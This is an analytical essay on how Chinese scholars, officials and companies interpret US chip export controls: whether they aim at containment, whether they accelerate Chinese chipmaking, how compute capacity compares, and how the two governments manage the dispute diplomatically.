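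Liu Zhikuo and Lu Jingjing measured part of this growth in *美国对华制裁清单的框架体系与运行机制* (2025), also from Fudan. They combined the sanctions lists of several American departments from 1997 to 2024 and found that the lists had grown rapidly since 2018 and increasingly singled out China's strategic high-tech companies. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, sees the pressure now reaching AI models themselves. Its *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a White House memorandum and bills in Congress against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

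However, controls can also expand without a plan to contain China, because each new rule closes a gap that the previous one left open. If Washington blocks sales of a chip, China can try to make it, so Washington also restricts the tools for making it. Chinese companies can still rent the chip abroad, and the Commerce Department cited this gap as the reason for the November 2026 rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

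John Lee, a consultant on Chinese technology, offers a similar explanation in Fulcrum's *The “Small Yard, High Fence” Mirage*. So many technologies have both civilian and military uses, and supply chains are so entangled, that concerns about one product easily spread to others. When Washington introduced the chip controls, American officials said these did not need to cover older "legacy" chips and that it was even desirable for China to keep making them. This fits poorly with the view that Washington planned from the start to stop the whole Chinese chip industry. But by 2024 the Commerce Department was surveying the market for legacy chips as a matter of national security, and members of Congress were demanding action. Lee also notes that Washington suspended export licences after news of an advanced Huawei chip. Restrictions triggered by Chinese success give China more reason to think that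 its success is the target.

#### Other countries

On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had revoked a licence to ship some of its chipmaking machines to China. In *U.S. Should Change Its Distorted Perception of China*, published in the science ministry's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, Gong (2024) blamed an American request and wrote that high-tech containment had become the core of American strategy. A year earlier, the chip analyst Gu Wenjun had also written that Japan and the Netherlands were acting under American pressure. Gu urged the Chinese industry to keep working with Dutch and Japanese suppliers, however, because cutting ties in anger would only help Washington isolate China (translated by Zhang and Welch, 2023, in *Elite China Reacts to Export Controls*).

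In *网络性权力与美国主导的多边出口管制合作*, Fudan researchers Pan Rui and Xie Chen argue that Washington needs other governments to cooperate because a control fails if the target can buy a substitute elsewhere, and because acting alone costs American exporters business. Washington therefore uses its central position in the industry to reward countries that cooperate and penalise those that don't. Pan and Xie see this as a dominant state protecting its power, but the mechanism would be the same if the aim were purely military. Pressure on the Netherlands shows that Washington wanted the controls to work, but is little evidence of its motive.

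Unlike the Dutch restrictions, which limited what China could buy, the 2025 warning about Huawei's chips concerned what companies around the world might buy from China. Washington's legal argument was that Huawei had probably used American technology to develop the chips. But discouraging a foreign company from using a Chinese chip reduces Huawei's sales and does little to keep American chips away from the Chinese military. Duchâtel and colleagues report that Wang Ning, a researcher at an institute under China's Ministry of Commerce, therefore sees a change in American policy from restricting what China can acquire to undermining the market for Chinese chips. The warning is some of the best evidence that Washington wants to do more than keep chips from being used by China's military.

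#### Relaxation as a tactic

Chinese scholars gave little weight to American concessions even before the chip controls. In *特朗普政府对华禁运政策及运行体系研究*, Hu Peng and colleagues (2019), from a branch of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two academies of social sciences, studied the first Trump administration's export bans. They concluded that Washington would keep adjusting the details but would not give up its basic aim of long-term containment. Liu Jin of Nankai University made a similar argument about the Biden administration, which preferred graded restrictions to a general break with China. Liu's *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* (2024) describes this approach as still decoupling, but in a more deceptive and dangerous form.

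The CICIR team predicted in May 2025 that under Trump, export controls on China "will only tighten, never loosen". Two months later, Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip, and lifted its ban on chip-design software. Yet Duchâtel and colleagues found that Chinese analysts saw these moves as part of the same long-term strategy. Cai still argued in August 2026 that Trump's withdrawal of Biden's rules had not eased the competition, because the administration was now promoting American chips, models and standards abroad.

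Some relaxations were tactical. Washington lifted the software ban as China agreed to speed up shipments of rare earths, and Lutnick intended chip sales to keep Chinese developers dependent. But the containment theory cannot be tested if both tightening and loosening count as proof of it. If containment makes tightening more likely, a relaxation must count at least slightly against it. How much should depend on what Washington gave up and received in return.

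### Sales, reversals and lobbyists

Washington has eased its controls considerably, which a government determined to stop Chinese AI would be unlikely to do. It allowed H20 sales to resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue that Nvidia and AMD earned from the permitted chips in China, and later allowed sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20.

According to Duchâtel and colleagues, Zhang Xin of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing gave four reasons for the H20 decision, none of which involved a hidden plan. The military argument for the ban was weak, because foreign experts believed the Chinese military deliberately avoids foreign chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C already outperformed the H20. Nvidia was losing money. And American companies had bought so many of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips that the H20 could not threaten their lead. The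 last reason suggests that Washington will let China have chips as long as America stays ahead.

Nvidia's success also weakens the contrast that Xiao and Zhang drew with the 1980s. Their article appeared as Trump was returning to office, and within months American companies had helped overturn the AI Diffusion Rule and the H20 ban. The government was therefore no longer simply overriding their commercial interests. CICIR's own account describes companies led by Nvidia campaigning against the diffusion rule.

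American policy has also been less orderly than talk of a grand strategy implies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a government torn between making deals with China and enforcing its controls strictly. The remote-access rule also had an unusual origin. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (the Bureau of Industry and Security). By contrast, Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences think that Trump has continued and upgraded his predecessors' China strategy. Their 2026 paper, *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹*, calls it more systematic, more radical and more indirect than before.

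*How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) argues that a country's technology strategy depends heavily on its constitution, laws and domestic institutions, as well as on its rivals. Some Chinese scholars also emphasise American domestic politics. Cai told Guancha.cn that the Pentagon worries about worst cases, while the Commerce Department has to weigh security against the markets American companies lose. Zhu Feng and Ling Banghao of Nanjing University argue that Washington has consistently tried to hold down China's high technology, but in *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* (2025) they doubt that it can keep this up, because Americans increasingly disagree about China and allies have little reason to join in.

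Supporters of the containment reading can reasonably answer that Americans may argue over methods and still share an aim. The experts interviewed in *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings*, a *Global Times* article (Hu and Liu, 2026), say that both American parties want to preserve technological superiority and limit China's progress in advanced AI. Cai likewise finds agreement in Washington that the United States must compete, and disagreement only about how to do it and what to sacrifice for it. So the reversals do not rule out a common purpose, but they make a fixed plan to stop China's rise less likely, because a chip company could not so easily change such a plan.

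### Which aim does the evidence support?

Chinese writers often treat three possible American aims as one: keeping advanced AI out of Chinese weapons, staying ahead of China in AI and chips, and stopping China from developing. The three aims would lead to different policies.

| Aim | What one would expect | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny military uses | Limits on any chip useful for military AI, whoever buys it | Country-wide rules; curbs on resale and rental | Cutting off chips for a Huawei laptop; warnings against using Huawei's AI chips abroad |
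| Keep a lead | Limits on the best products, sales of weaker ones, promotion of American AI | Sullivan's call for "as large of a lead as possible"; H20 sales | Trading the design-software ban for rare earths |
| Stop China's development | Restrictions across the economy that rarely loosen | Growing lists; new attention to legacy chips | Continued ordinary trade; legal chip sales; early acceptance of legacy chips |

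The second aim fits best. American officials do worry about military uses, but that cannot explain every measure. After discussing flight simulators, Axelrod cited Sullivan on America's scientific and technological edge. Sullivan has since left office. His 2026 article, *The Tech High Ground*, calls technology the central front in the rivalry and discusses how to gain "the advantage over China".

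Some American analysts say plainly that Washington has tried to extend its lead by slowing China down. Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, writing for CSIS, described the 2022 controls as an attempt to strangle China's AI ambitions. A Peking University institute translated their study as *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制* and repeated the charge in an editor's note. Chinese readers therefore don't have to rely on their own government for this interpretation. But Harithas and Schumacher were outside analysts, so their study is weaker evidence of official intentions than Sullivan's speeches.

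Some Chinese accounts go further and count America's efforts to improve itself as hostile. In *博弈特朗普2.0，发展和壮大中国经济*, the economist Zhu Min and two co-authors (Zhu, Gong and Yang, 2024) describe a "three-dimensional" American system for holding back China's economy. It consists of direct suppression, an alliance of Western countries, and industrial policy that restrains China indirectly by making America more competitive. Cai and Wang include American science education and tax credits for clean energy in the "tech war", although they class these as defensive. By this standard, almost any American attempt to stay ahead would count as containment.

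In 2023, Xi told Biden that suppressing Chinese technology meant containing China's development. Whether a US lead in chips would stop that development depends on how much AI matters. China can fall behind in AI and still grow richer if AI remains one industry among many, but if most future growth and military power come to depend on it, a country that stays far behind in advanced chips may fall behind in nearly everything. Sullivan set no upper limit on the lead he wanted, so Chinese planners have reason to prepare for that outcome even if nobody in Washington intends it.

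## Why do some in China say the controls help it?

Many of the Chinese writers who think Washington wants to hold their country back also expect that effort to fail. Some argue that the controls are helping China because they have made Chinese companies buy and improve Chinese chips years sooner than they otherwise would have. This argument is somewhat convincing for Huawei and the rest of the chip industry, but much weaker for Chinese AI as a whole, which has had far less computing power than it could have bought without the controls.

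### Who makes the argument

Fei Junzi, the pen name of a writer at the think tank of an electronics trade body in Shenzhen, summed up the idea in May 2025 as "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration" (短期承压，长期加速). According to Duchâtel and colleagues, Fei cites the progress of Chinese software for designing older kinds of chip and the success of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Fei expects the United States to keep its lead at the high end, including in CUDA, the software that ties developers to Nvidia, while China leads in older chips and some specialised uses.

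Huawei's leaders make the same case. In June 2026 its chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that American restrictions had unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry, according to *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026). The company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said of Donald Trump, whose first administration tried to cut Huawei off from advanced chips, "Pass on our thanks to him". Stan's *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (2026) reports the remark, which comes from a *New York Times* interview, and says that Huawei executives call a gilded hallway at their headquarters the Trump Corridor.

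Chinese media present the controls as a hardship that brings rewards. *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), a feature on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), begins with Washington's blacklisting of Huawei in May 2019 and ends with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek running a model on Huawei chips. Its summary adapts a proverb about planting trees to say that the best time to develop Chinese chips was seven years ago and the next best time is now. Shen Yi, an outspoken professor at Fudan University, wrote in 2025 that American hegemony "forces us" to become "hexagonal warriors", slang for people who are good at everything. Shen compared a company that relies on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundation.

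Other Chinese scholars claim less. Wang Ning, at the commerce ministry's research institute, argues that American chip policy will fail because China has a huge industrial base in which to apply AI. That would mean China succeeding despite the controls. Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy, is more cautious still. In one of the three short essays that make up *What does the China-US rivalry mean for the semiconductor industry?* (Creemers, Lin and Dong, 2024), she writes that sanctions have hurt Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC without stopping China's progress. But she also thinks they block the way to the most valuable parts of the industry, scare off customers, and cut Chinese researchers off from foreign colleagues.

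### How a ban could help

In another essay in the same set, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University gives the clearest account of how sanctions might speed up Chinese chipmaking. Before the controls, Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, but most preferred not to. Even Huawei ordered its high-end chips from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading maker of them.

This choice made sense for each buyer but held Chinese chips back, because chipmakers improve largely through practice. A factory learns which steps ruin chips by making many of them, and programmers find faults in a chip's software when customers run real work on it. Chipmakers therefore need customers for their mediocre early versions, but no company wanted to buy these for the benefit of its competitors.

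The controls restrict Chinese companies' access to better foreign chips. A company that may lose its foreign supplier at any moment has its own reasons to want a good Chinese one, so it now shares the state's interest in developing domestic suppliers. Its orders give Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market, income to develop the next generation of chips, and practice that helps them make those chips better. The controls therefore work much like a protective tariff imposed by a foreign government.

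Chinese subsidies strengthen the effect. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes a development zone in Beijing that refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese AI chips and 30 percent if it does not. On a bill of 10 million yuan, a company would pay 6 million for Chinese computing and 7 million for foreign, so a Chinese supplier could charge about 17 percent more for the same work without losing the customer. Hangzhou refunds 30 and 20 percent. Discounts of this size would probably not have won over many companies while they could buy Nvidia's best chips freely, but they matter more when those chips are scarce.

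DeepSeek and Huawei show how the learning works. Shan and Patel argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek has good models but "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei has chips but no leading AI laboratory to prove what the chips can do. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released versions of its programming tools that work on Huawei's Ascend chips. Other Chinese developers can now use these tools, so DeepSeek's effort to cope with the shortage makes Huawei's chips more attractive to them.

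Sun sees a loop in this. Scarcity makes companies depend on subsidised Chinese computing. The subsidies reward them for acquiring new capabilities by any route, including distillation from American models, which leads Washington to tighten the controls again. But he adds that the loop continues only while Chinese chips are good enough to produce competitive models. If the gap becomes too wide, companies will depend on the state and still fail.

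The controls also differ from a tariff because they restrict the machinery that the protected industry needs. A country that protects its own industry normally lets it buy the best machinery in the world, but since 2022 Washington has restricted chipmaking machines as well as chips. The ban on chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers, but the ban on machines makes it harder for them to serve those customers. A Chinese chip designer would do best if Washington banned sales of Nvidia's chips to China but allowed sales of ASML's chipmaking machines.

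### What came before October 2022

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the 2022 rules. In 2014, the central government set up a $21 billion national chip fund. The next year it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan whose detailed roadmap aimed to replace most imports in key industries within ten years. CSIS argues that the decisive shock for China's leaders came in April 2018 and involved ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment.

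ZTE had illegally sold equipment containing American chips to Iran. It pleaded guilty and paid a $1.2 billion fine, then broke the terms of the settlement and lied about it. In response, the US government barred it from buying American chips. ZTE could not build its products without them, so production and sales nearly stopped, and within months the company, which had been profitable and growing, was close to bankruptcy. Trump rescued it after Xi Jinping asked him personally to intervene.

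After this, China's leaders treated chips mainly as a matter of national security. In November 2018, Xi said that protectionism abroad was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance", an early version of the acceleration argument from the top of the party. State media removed "self-reliance" from their international editions. In September 2020, Xi compared the urgency of the task to that of China's nuclear weapons programme.

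Beijing then added $35 billion to the national chip fund in 2019, and local governments set up 15 funds worth another $25 billion. In July 2020 the central government exempted most chip companies from import duties and profit taxes, some for as long as ten years. A senior American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove American technology from its chip supply was "already an eleven" before October 2022. The official had a motive for saying so, since it implied that the new controls would not provoke China to do anything it wasn't already doing.

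This history suggests that the 2022 rules don't deserve most of the credit. It does not refute the broader claim that American pressure speeds up China's progress, because the measures against ZTE and Huawei were also export controls. Xu and the Phoenix feature both begin their accounts with Huawei's blacklisting in 2019.

The later rules may have changed companies' behaviour more than the government's. After the ZTE affair, Chinese companies stockpiled foreign chips and machines, buying so much more than they needed that suppliers called it "non-market demand". Companies stockpile when they fear losing a supplier they would rather keep. Many more of them needed a Chinese replacement only after Washington restricted the best AI chips for the whole country. Zhang Xin, the Beijing scholar who defended the logic of allowing H20 sales, similarly thinks those sales could temporarily slow the switch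 to Chinese chips.

The statistical evidence is suggestive but thin. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, copied language-model projects to work on them. They looked at the periods around four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. The weekly average rose by 0.143 copies per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. But they classed developers by the time of day they were active, a rough method that probably counts many Europeans as Chinese.

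Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, China gained on the United States in research on making AI run with less computing power. They counted papers, so part of the gain may reflect China's growing output of AI research overall. They describe their results as associations and do not claim to have shown that the controls caused them.

DeepSeek's skill at getting more out of its chips is a popular example of scarcity breeding invention, but it may also come from the team's origins in computerised financial trading. The Phoenix feature reports that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, gave this explanation, saying that programmers in that field are used to making their machines run as fast as possible. Lee also said Nvidia's chief executive once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice.

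### Chips and computing power in late 2026

Chips are the only one of Made in China 2025's ten priority industries where the government missed its targets, according to Duchâtel and colleagues. Most of the other nine faced much lighter foreign restrictions, which suggests that the controls slowed the chip industry. But advanced chips are also unusually hard to make, and China might have missed these targets even without controls.

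Researchers at Epoch AI, an American research group, have made the most detailed recent comparisons. They measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives the figures for all data centres.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | Huawei: 1.5 million | Nvidia: about 6 million |
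| Performance of a leading chip | Ascend 950: half an H100 | B300: about seven Ascend 950s |
| A leading AI data centre | Horinger: 81,000 H100-equivalents | Colossus 2: about 14 times as much |
| Power capacity of all data centres | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts |

Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The paper projects that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030, mainly because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and will probably not make its own before then. Huawei tries to compensate by linking thousands of weaker chips into one system, but the more chips it links, the harder it is to keep them all communicating at full speed.

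In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips. The method has a wide margin of error, giving a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the highest figure is about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

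Chips, which Washington restricts, are a bigger obstacle for China than buildings and electricity. China trails America by much more in chips than in data-centre power. Its data centres have more than two-fifths of the power capacity of America's, although this figure includes many that do no AI work.

Fei's side can also point to successes. By June 2026, Huawei and other Chinese companies had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), though Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia chips contributed. On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950.

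DeepSeek said that this system was already handling large numbers of real users. According to company figures in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (short pieces of text), half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second. The system was this fast partly because it could reuse stored results for 97 percent of the text it received. The code is for inference, which means running a trained model, as the title of TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) indicates. It shows that Chinese chips can serve a popular model, but not whether they can train the next one as well as Nvidia's can.

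### Why Chinese models are so close

Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips do. In *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) puts the American lead in models at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine, though this is a blog post and so a rough guide. Supporters of the acceleration argument could take this as their best evidence, since China has almost kept up despite the controls.

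But Chinese developers kept up partly by using American technology. Parekh names smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 rules.

Rented foreign chips supplied a large part of China's computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put the foreign computing power that China used remotely in 2026 at about a million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year would equal about 750,000 H100s if they all matched the Ascend 950. The two estimates come from different sources and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that China got more computing power from rented foreign chips than from a year of Huawei's production.

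Sun gives another reason for the small gap, drawing on Lennart Heim, an expert on computing power. Training one leading model takes only a fraction of a country's total computing power, so a country can be far behind in the total and still produce a few excellent models. The shortage instead limits how many customers companies can serve and how many experiments they can run.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 will provide clearer evidence, because Chinese companies stand to lose rented chips while Washington and American AI companies are trying to stop distillation. If Chinese models are still within a few months of the frontier in 2028, Fei's forecast will look much stronger than it does now. A widening gap would suggest that foreign chips had been making up for the weakness of Chinese ones.

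### Sellers and buyers

Huawei sells chips, so a ban on its strongest competitor brings it customers. Companies that need to buy chips have less reason to welcome the ban. *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, reports that the Chinese AI industry had been warning for months that it did not have enough chips to serve its customers. Trivium estimates that Chinese AI laboratories earn about a hundredth of what their American rivals do, and thinks that limited computing power is capping their growth.

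It also argues that Beijing is protecting chipmakers at the expense of the companies that use chips, and that China "can't build a domestic AI chip industry by starving its only customers." This is a serious problem for the acceleration argument, because the learning process depends on customers' spending, and an AI company that loses business for lack of chips has less money to pay Huawei the next year.

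Shortages have hurt Huawei itself. It was once the world's largest smartphone maker, but its market share collapsed after the sanctions and took several years to recover. Creemers also reports that China's chip output fell by 17 percent in the months after October 2022, although chip sales were falling worldwide at the time.

Whether the controls have helped China depends on whether one looks at its chip industry or its access to computing power. Huawei's AI chips are probably better, and certainly more widely used, than they would be if Chinese companies could still buy anything Nvidia makes. But without the controls, those companies would have had Nvidia's chips, and far more computing power, all along.

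### A forecast, a comfort and a call to work

Fei's forecast of "long-term acceleration" is almost impossible to disprove because he set no date for it. It may appeal to people partly because it is comforting. A company that lost much of its phone business can present the loss as the start of its success, and a public that keeps hearing about new American restrictions can believe that each will backfire. Duchâtel and colleagues caution that China tightly controls communication with foreigners and that doubts tend to stay hidden from them. Confidence expressed in public is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese engineers and officials expect.

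Senior leaders use the idea that the controls help China mainly to mobilise effort. On 29 April 2026, Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, told a technology conference in Fuzhou that China had to develop AI through its own innovation to be sure of surviving "any containment or suppression". He called for "full-chain breakthroughs in core technologies", meaning progress at every stage from chipmaking tools to finished models. Trivium China took both quotations from the Chinese government's website.

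Ding used the grave word "containment", which the ministries avoided in November. But he described it as something China must be able to survive, and did not claim in these remarks that it was making China stronger. A leader can ask for great effort to survive pressure without promising that the country will benefit from it.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, shows how much Beijing intends to do. Before it was adopted, Duchâtel and colleagues listed targets that included chip sales of more than 2.4 trillion yuan (about €288 billion), output of 600 billion chips a year and half of the world's capacity for making older kinds of chips. The targets also included full self-sufficiency in chips below 22 nanometres and breakthroughs at 7 to 10 and 3 to 5 nanometres. In January 2026, eight ministries issued a guideline on using AI in manufacturing, which endorsed vouchers to help companies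 pay for computing power.

In 2025, Chinese analysts similarly predicted that the country would stay on this course even if Washington relaxed its controls. That is hard to reconcile with the acceleration argument, unless the controls mainly change how companies behave rather than the government's goals. Beijing has also repeatedly asked Washington to lift its restrictions, which suggests that China's leaders do not see the controls as a benefit.

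## Who in China treats the controls as a dispute to be managed?

Some Chinese scholars and officials see the chip controls as one quarrel within a long relationship, and think the two governments can limit it by bargaining. Few of them trust Washington's intentions, and some call its policy containment. Some favor bargaining because they think China is now strong enough to do it well, others because they want a calm period in which China can develop, and at least one blamed boastful Chinese nationalism for making matters worse. Xi and Trump met three times in 2026 and adopted a shared formula for a stable relationship, but they announced no agreement on chips.

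### A stronger hand

Tu Xinquan, a trade expert at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, argued for patience three weeks after the American rules of December 2024. In *Countermeasures to safeguard China interests* (Cheng, 2024), an interview for the state newspaper *China Daily*, he said that American measures become less effective as Washington escalates them. Washington had hoped to hold back Chinese technology cheaply, he said, and had found that strict controls did not work. He said China was ready to retaliate, for example by restricting rare earths, but its real goal was development. He therefore advised Beijing to trade more with all countries, including the United States, and to remove the less visible barriers that foreign companies face in China.

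If the controls weaken over time, waiting does China little harm, while retaliation could drive away suppliers and customers it still needs. But Tu's main evidence was that Huawei and SMIC had made progress despite the controls, which does not show that the controls were weakening. Two years later, Huawei was still far behind Nvidia.

Jin Canrong of Renmin University drew a more combative conclusion from China's growing strength. In November 2025, days after Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, he wrote that Beijing was more ready to fight back than in Trump's first term. Duchâtel and colleagues summarise his reasons as follows: China had become stronger in technology and industry, it had realised it had "its own cards to play", such as rare earths, and it had learned that Trump "bullies the weak and fears the strong". Jin did not expect the truce to end the tension.

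Da Wei, who directs Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), thinks such strength could calm the dispute. According to Yenching Academy's *China-US Relations*, he believes the two countries have reached "mutual assured disruption", a play on the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Washington had been disrupting Chinese supply chains for seven or eight years before Beijing hit back in 2025 with controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Each side can now do the other serious economic harm, which deters both from applying maximum pressure. Da does not think this situation is good, but he expects it to keep relations fairly stable for some years. In June 2026, CISS similarly argued that relations were becoming steadier even as the competition deepened.

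This theory has limits. The threat of Chinese retaliation did not stop Washington from issuing the remote-access rule of November 2026, which restricts the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. At most, the threat deters larger steps, such as a return to the tariffs of 2025, which reached 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones. It also works only as long as American industry needs Chinese minerals.

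### Scholars of a steadier relationship

Wang Jisi of Peking University, one of China's best-known experts on the United States, believes that Washington is trying to contain China and that the two countries should talk. In December 2025 he discussed the Trump administration's new National Security Strategy, which used milder language about China than its predecessors. The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025) quotes him as saying that American policy was in essence "still one of containment", both economically and geopolitically, and that Trump's approach was closer to Biden's and Obama's than many people assumed.

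Wang nevertheless called for more contact between the two countries, though he did not promise that it would produce trust. The two sides can settle disagreements about facts, such as China's growth rate, much more easily than disagreements about intentions. Each side cites its own evidence, and Wang doubted that arguing this way helps. Sinica Podcast's *Edge of Ruin* discusses a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Wang and the American scholar David M. Lampton, subtitled "a last chance to step back from the brink".

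Wu Xinbo, who heads Fudan University's Center for American Studies, is more hopeful. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he said in an interview translated in Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* that Washington was moving from a policy of competition and suppression towards one that valued stability. He thought progress would come more easily in trade than in technology, where China must rely mainly on its own efforts. But he predicted that Washington would have to relax its technology restrictions because American companies feared losing the Chinese market permanently. So far it has not done so. Washington had allowed some chip sales before he spoke, but it tightened its rules in June and again in November.

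Da Wei made a more cautious forecast in May. Caixin Global (2026) reported that he expected no change in the technology competition itself but thought Washington might ease some export controls.

Jia Qingguo, a professor at Peking University and a senior member of China's political advisory body, gives the most developed account of where new restrictions come from. *A rare opening for steadier China–U.S. relations in 2026* (Jia, 2026) describes the relationship as stable but fragile. Jia argues that Trump cares more about tariffs and deals than ideology, and that his hold over Republican voters discourages other Republicans from opposing him openly. He sees the danger to this stability as coming from officials who think Trump is too soft, from Congress, from American allies and from Taiwan.

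Jia also blames the routine work of US government departments. Because competition with China remains official policy, departments keep producing measures "aimed at containing China", often without direct instructions from senior politicians. Jia's examples include the 50 percent rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Washington suspended the rule after the two presidents met, which fits Jia's account. Similarly, the State Department said in May 2025 that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, but the plan stopped after Trump said publicly that they were welcome.

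Jia recommends an unofficial channel through which people close to the two leaders could explain actions that might look like deliberate provocations. Jia also says both sides should play down ideology and cooperate where their interests overlap, for instance on rules for AI. None of the recommendations deals directly with chips.

### A warning against boasting

Early in 2023, Wu Zihao, a Chinese writer on the chip industry, argued that China was partly to blame for its own difficulties. Wu, who had worked for TSMC and described himself as a 20-year veteran of the industry, attacked what he called "ignorant wolf-warrior thinking", a combative style of nationalism named after a series of patriotic action films. Zhang and Welch translated parts of his article in February 2023 and noted that it had disappeared from WeChat and other Chinese platforms within a day.

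Wu Zihao complained that Chinese commentators boasted of overtaking the West while Chinese factories still depended on Western machines. Those factories could already make 7-nanometre chips with foreign equipment. He estimated that with only Chinese equipment, even a successful national effort would get them no further than 28 nanometres, a much older generation, by 2030. He accepted that the American embargo could speed up Chinese research, but feared that arrogance would take the country past "the point of no return".

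In his article, he defended restraint as a way for the weaker side to avoid a fight it would lose, not as a plea for friendship with the United States. He saw nothing wrong with wanting to upset the existing order and advised China to "hunker down and bide our time" until it could strike decisively.

In the same weeks, the chip analyst Gu Wenjun also warned against emotional and populist reactions, though in the translated passages he did not blame nationalism for the conflict. He accepted that China had to retaliate in some cases, but wanted it to punish hostile companies only through the law and to consider subsidising friendly foreign companies that made more of their equipment in China. Public criticism of this kind carries risks for the writer, so the few surviving examples are weak evidence of how many people in the industry agree.

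### The formula of "strategic stability"

Xi proposed the new formula when Trump visited Beijing on 14 May 2026. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports Xi saying that the two presidents had agreed to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" to guide relations for the next three years and beyond. He defined this as cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences, and a peace that both sides can expect to last.

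In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" originally described a situation in which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could gain by striking first. Chinese scholars have extended the term to cover trade, supply chains and technology. Shen Yi, an outspoken Fudan professor, said in an interview translated by Tracking People's Daily that Washington could not speak of stability while stretching the idea of national security in technology. A *People's Daily* commentary after the summit compared proper competition to athletics, where each runner tries to go faster, rather than to boxing. It objected to gaining an advantage by "tying the hands and feet of others". The commentary did not mention the chip controls, but the phrase fits how Beijing sees them.

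Beijing also wanted to replace the term "strategic competition", which Washington had used for its China policy for years. The scholar Zhao Hai told Caixin Global that the older term crowded out cooperation. The White House used almost the same words as Xi in its summary. Da (2026), in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente*, calls this the first shared definition of the relationship in more than a decade, but the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the two governments defined the phrase differently. For the White House, the "cornerstone" of the agreement was two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, through which officials would handle future disputes.

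Wu Xinbo explained the change to *Global Times* in *Xi, Trump hold talks, agree on new vision for bilateral ties* (2026). He said that since Busan the two countries had achieved only "tactical stability", which was fragile because they didn't agree on major issues or cooperate in important fields. The formula was meant to bring about both agreement and cooperation.

### What the summits left out

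The formula and the accompanying deals left the chip issues unsettled. After the May summit, MOFCOM listed five preliminary outcomes, covering tariffs, the two boards, obstacles to farm trade, wider trade through mutual tariff cuts, and aircraft. The aircraft deal included an American guarantee to supply engines and parts, the only item on the list that protected China's access to American technology. An analysis of the summit by Fudan University's AI governance centre called the dispute over advanced chips a "long game".

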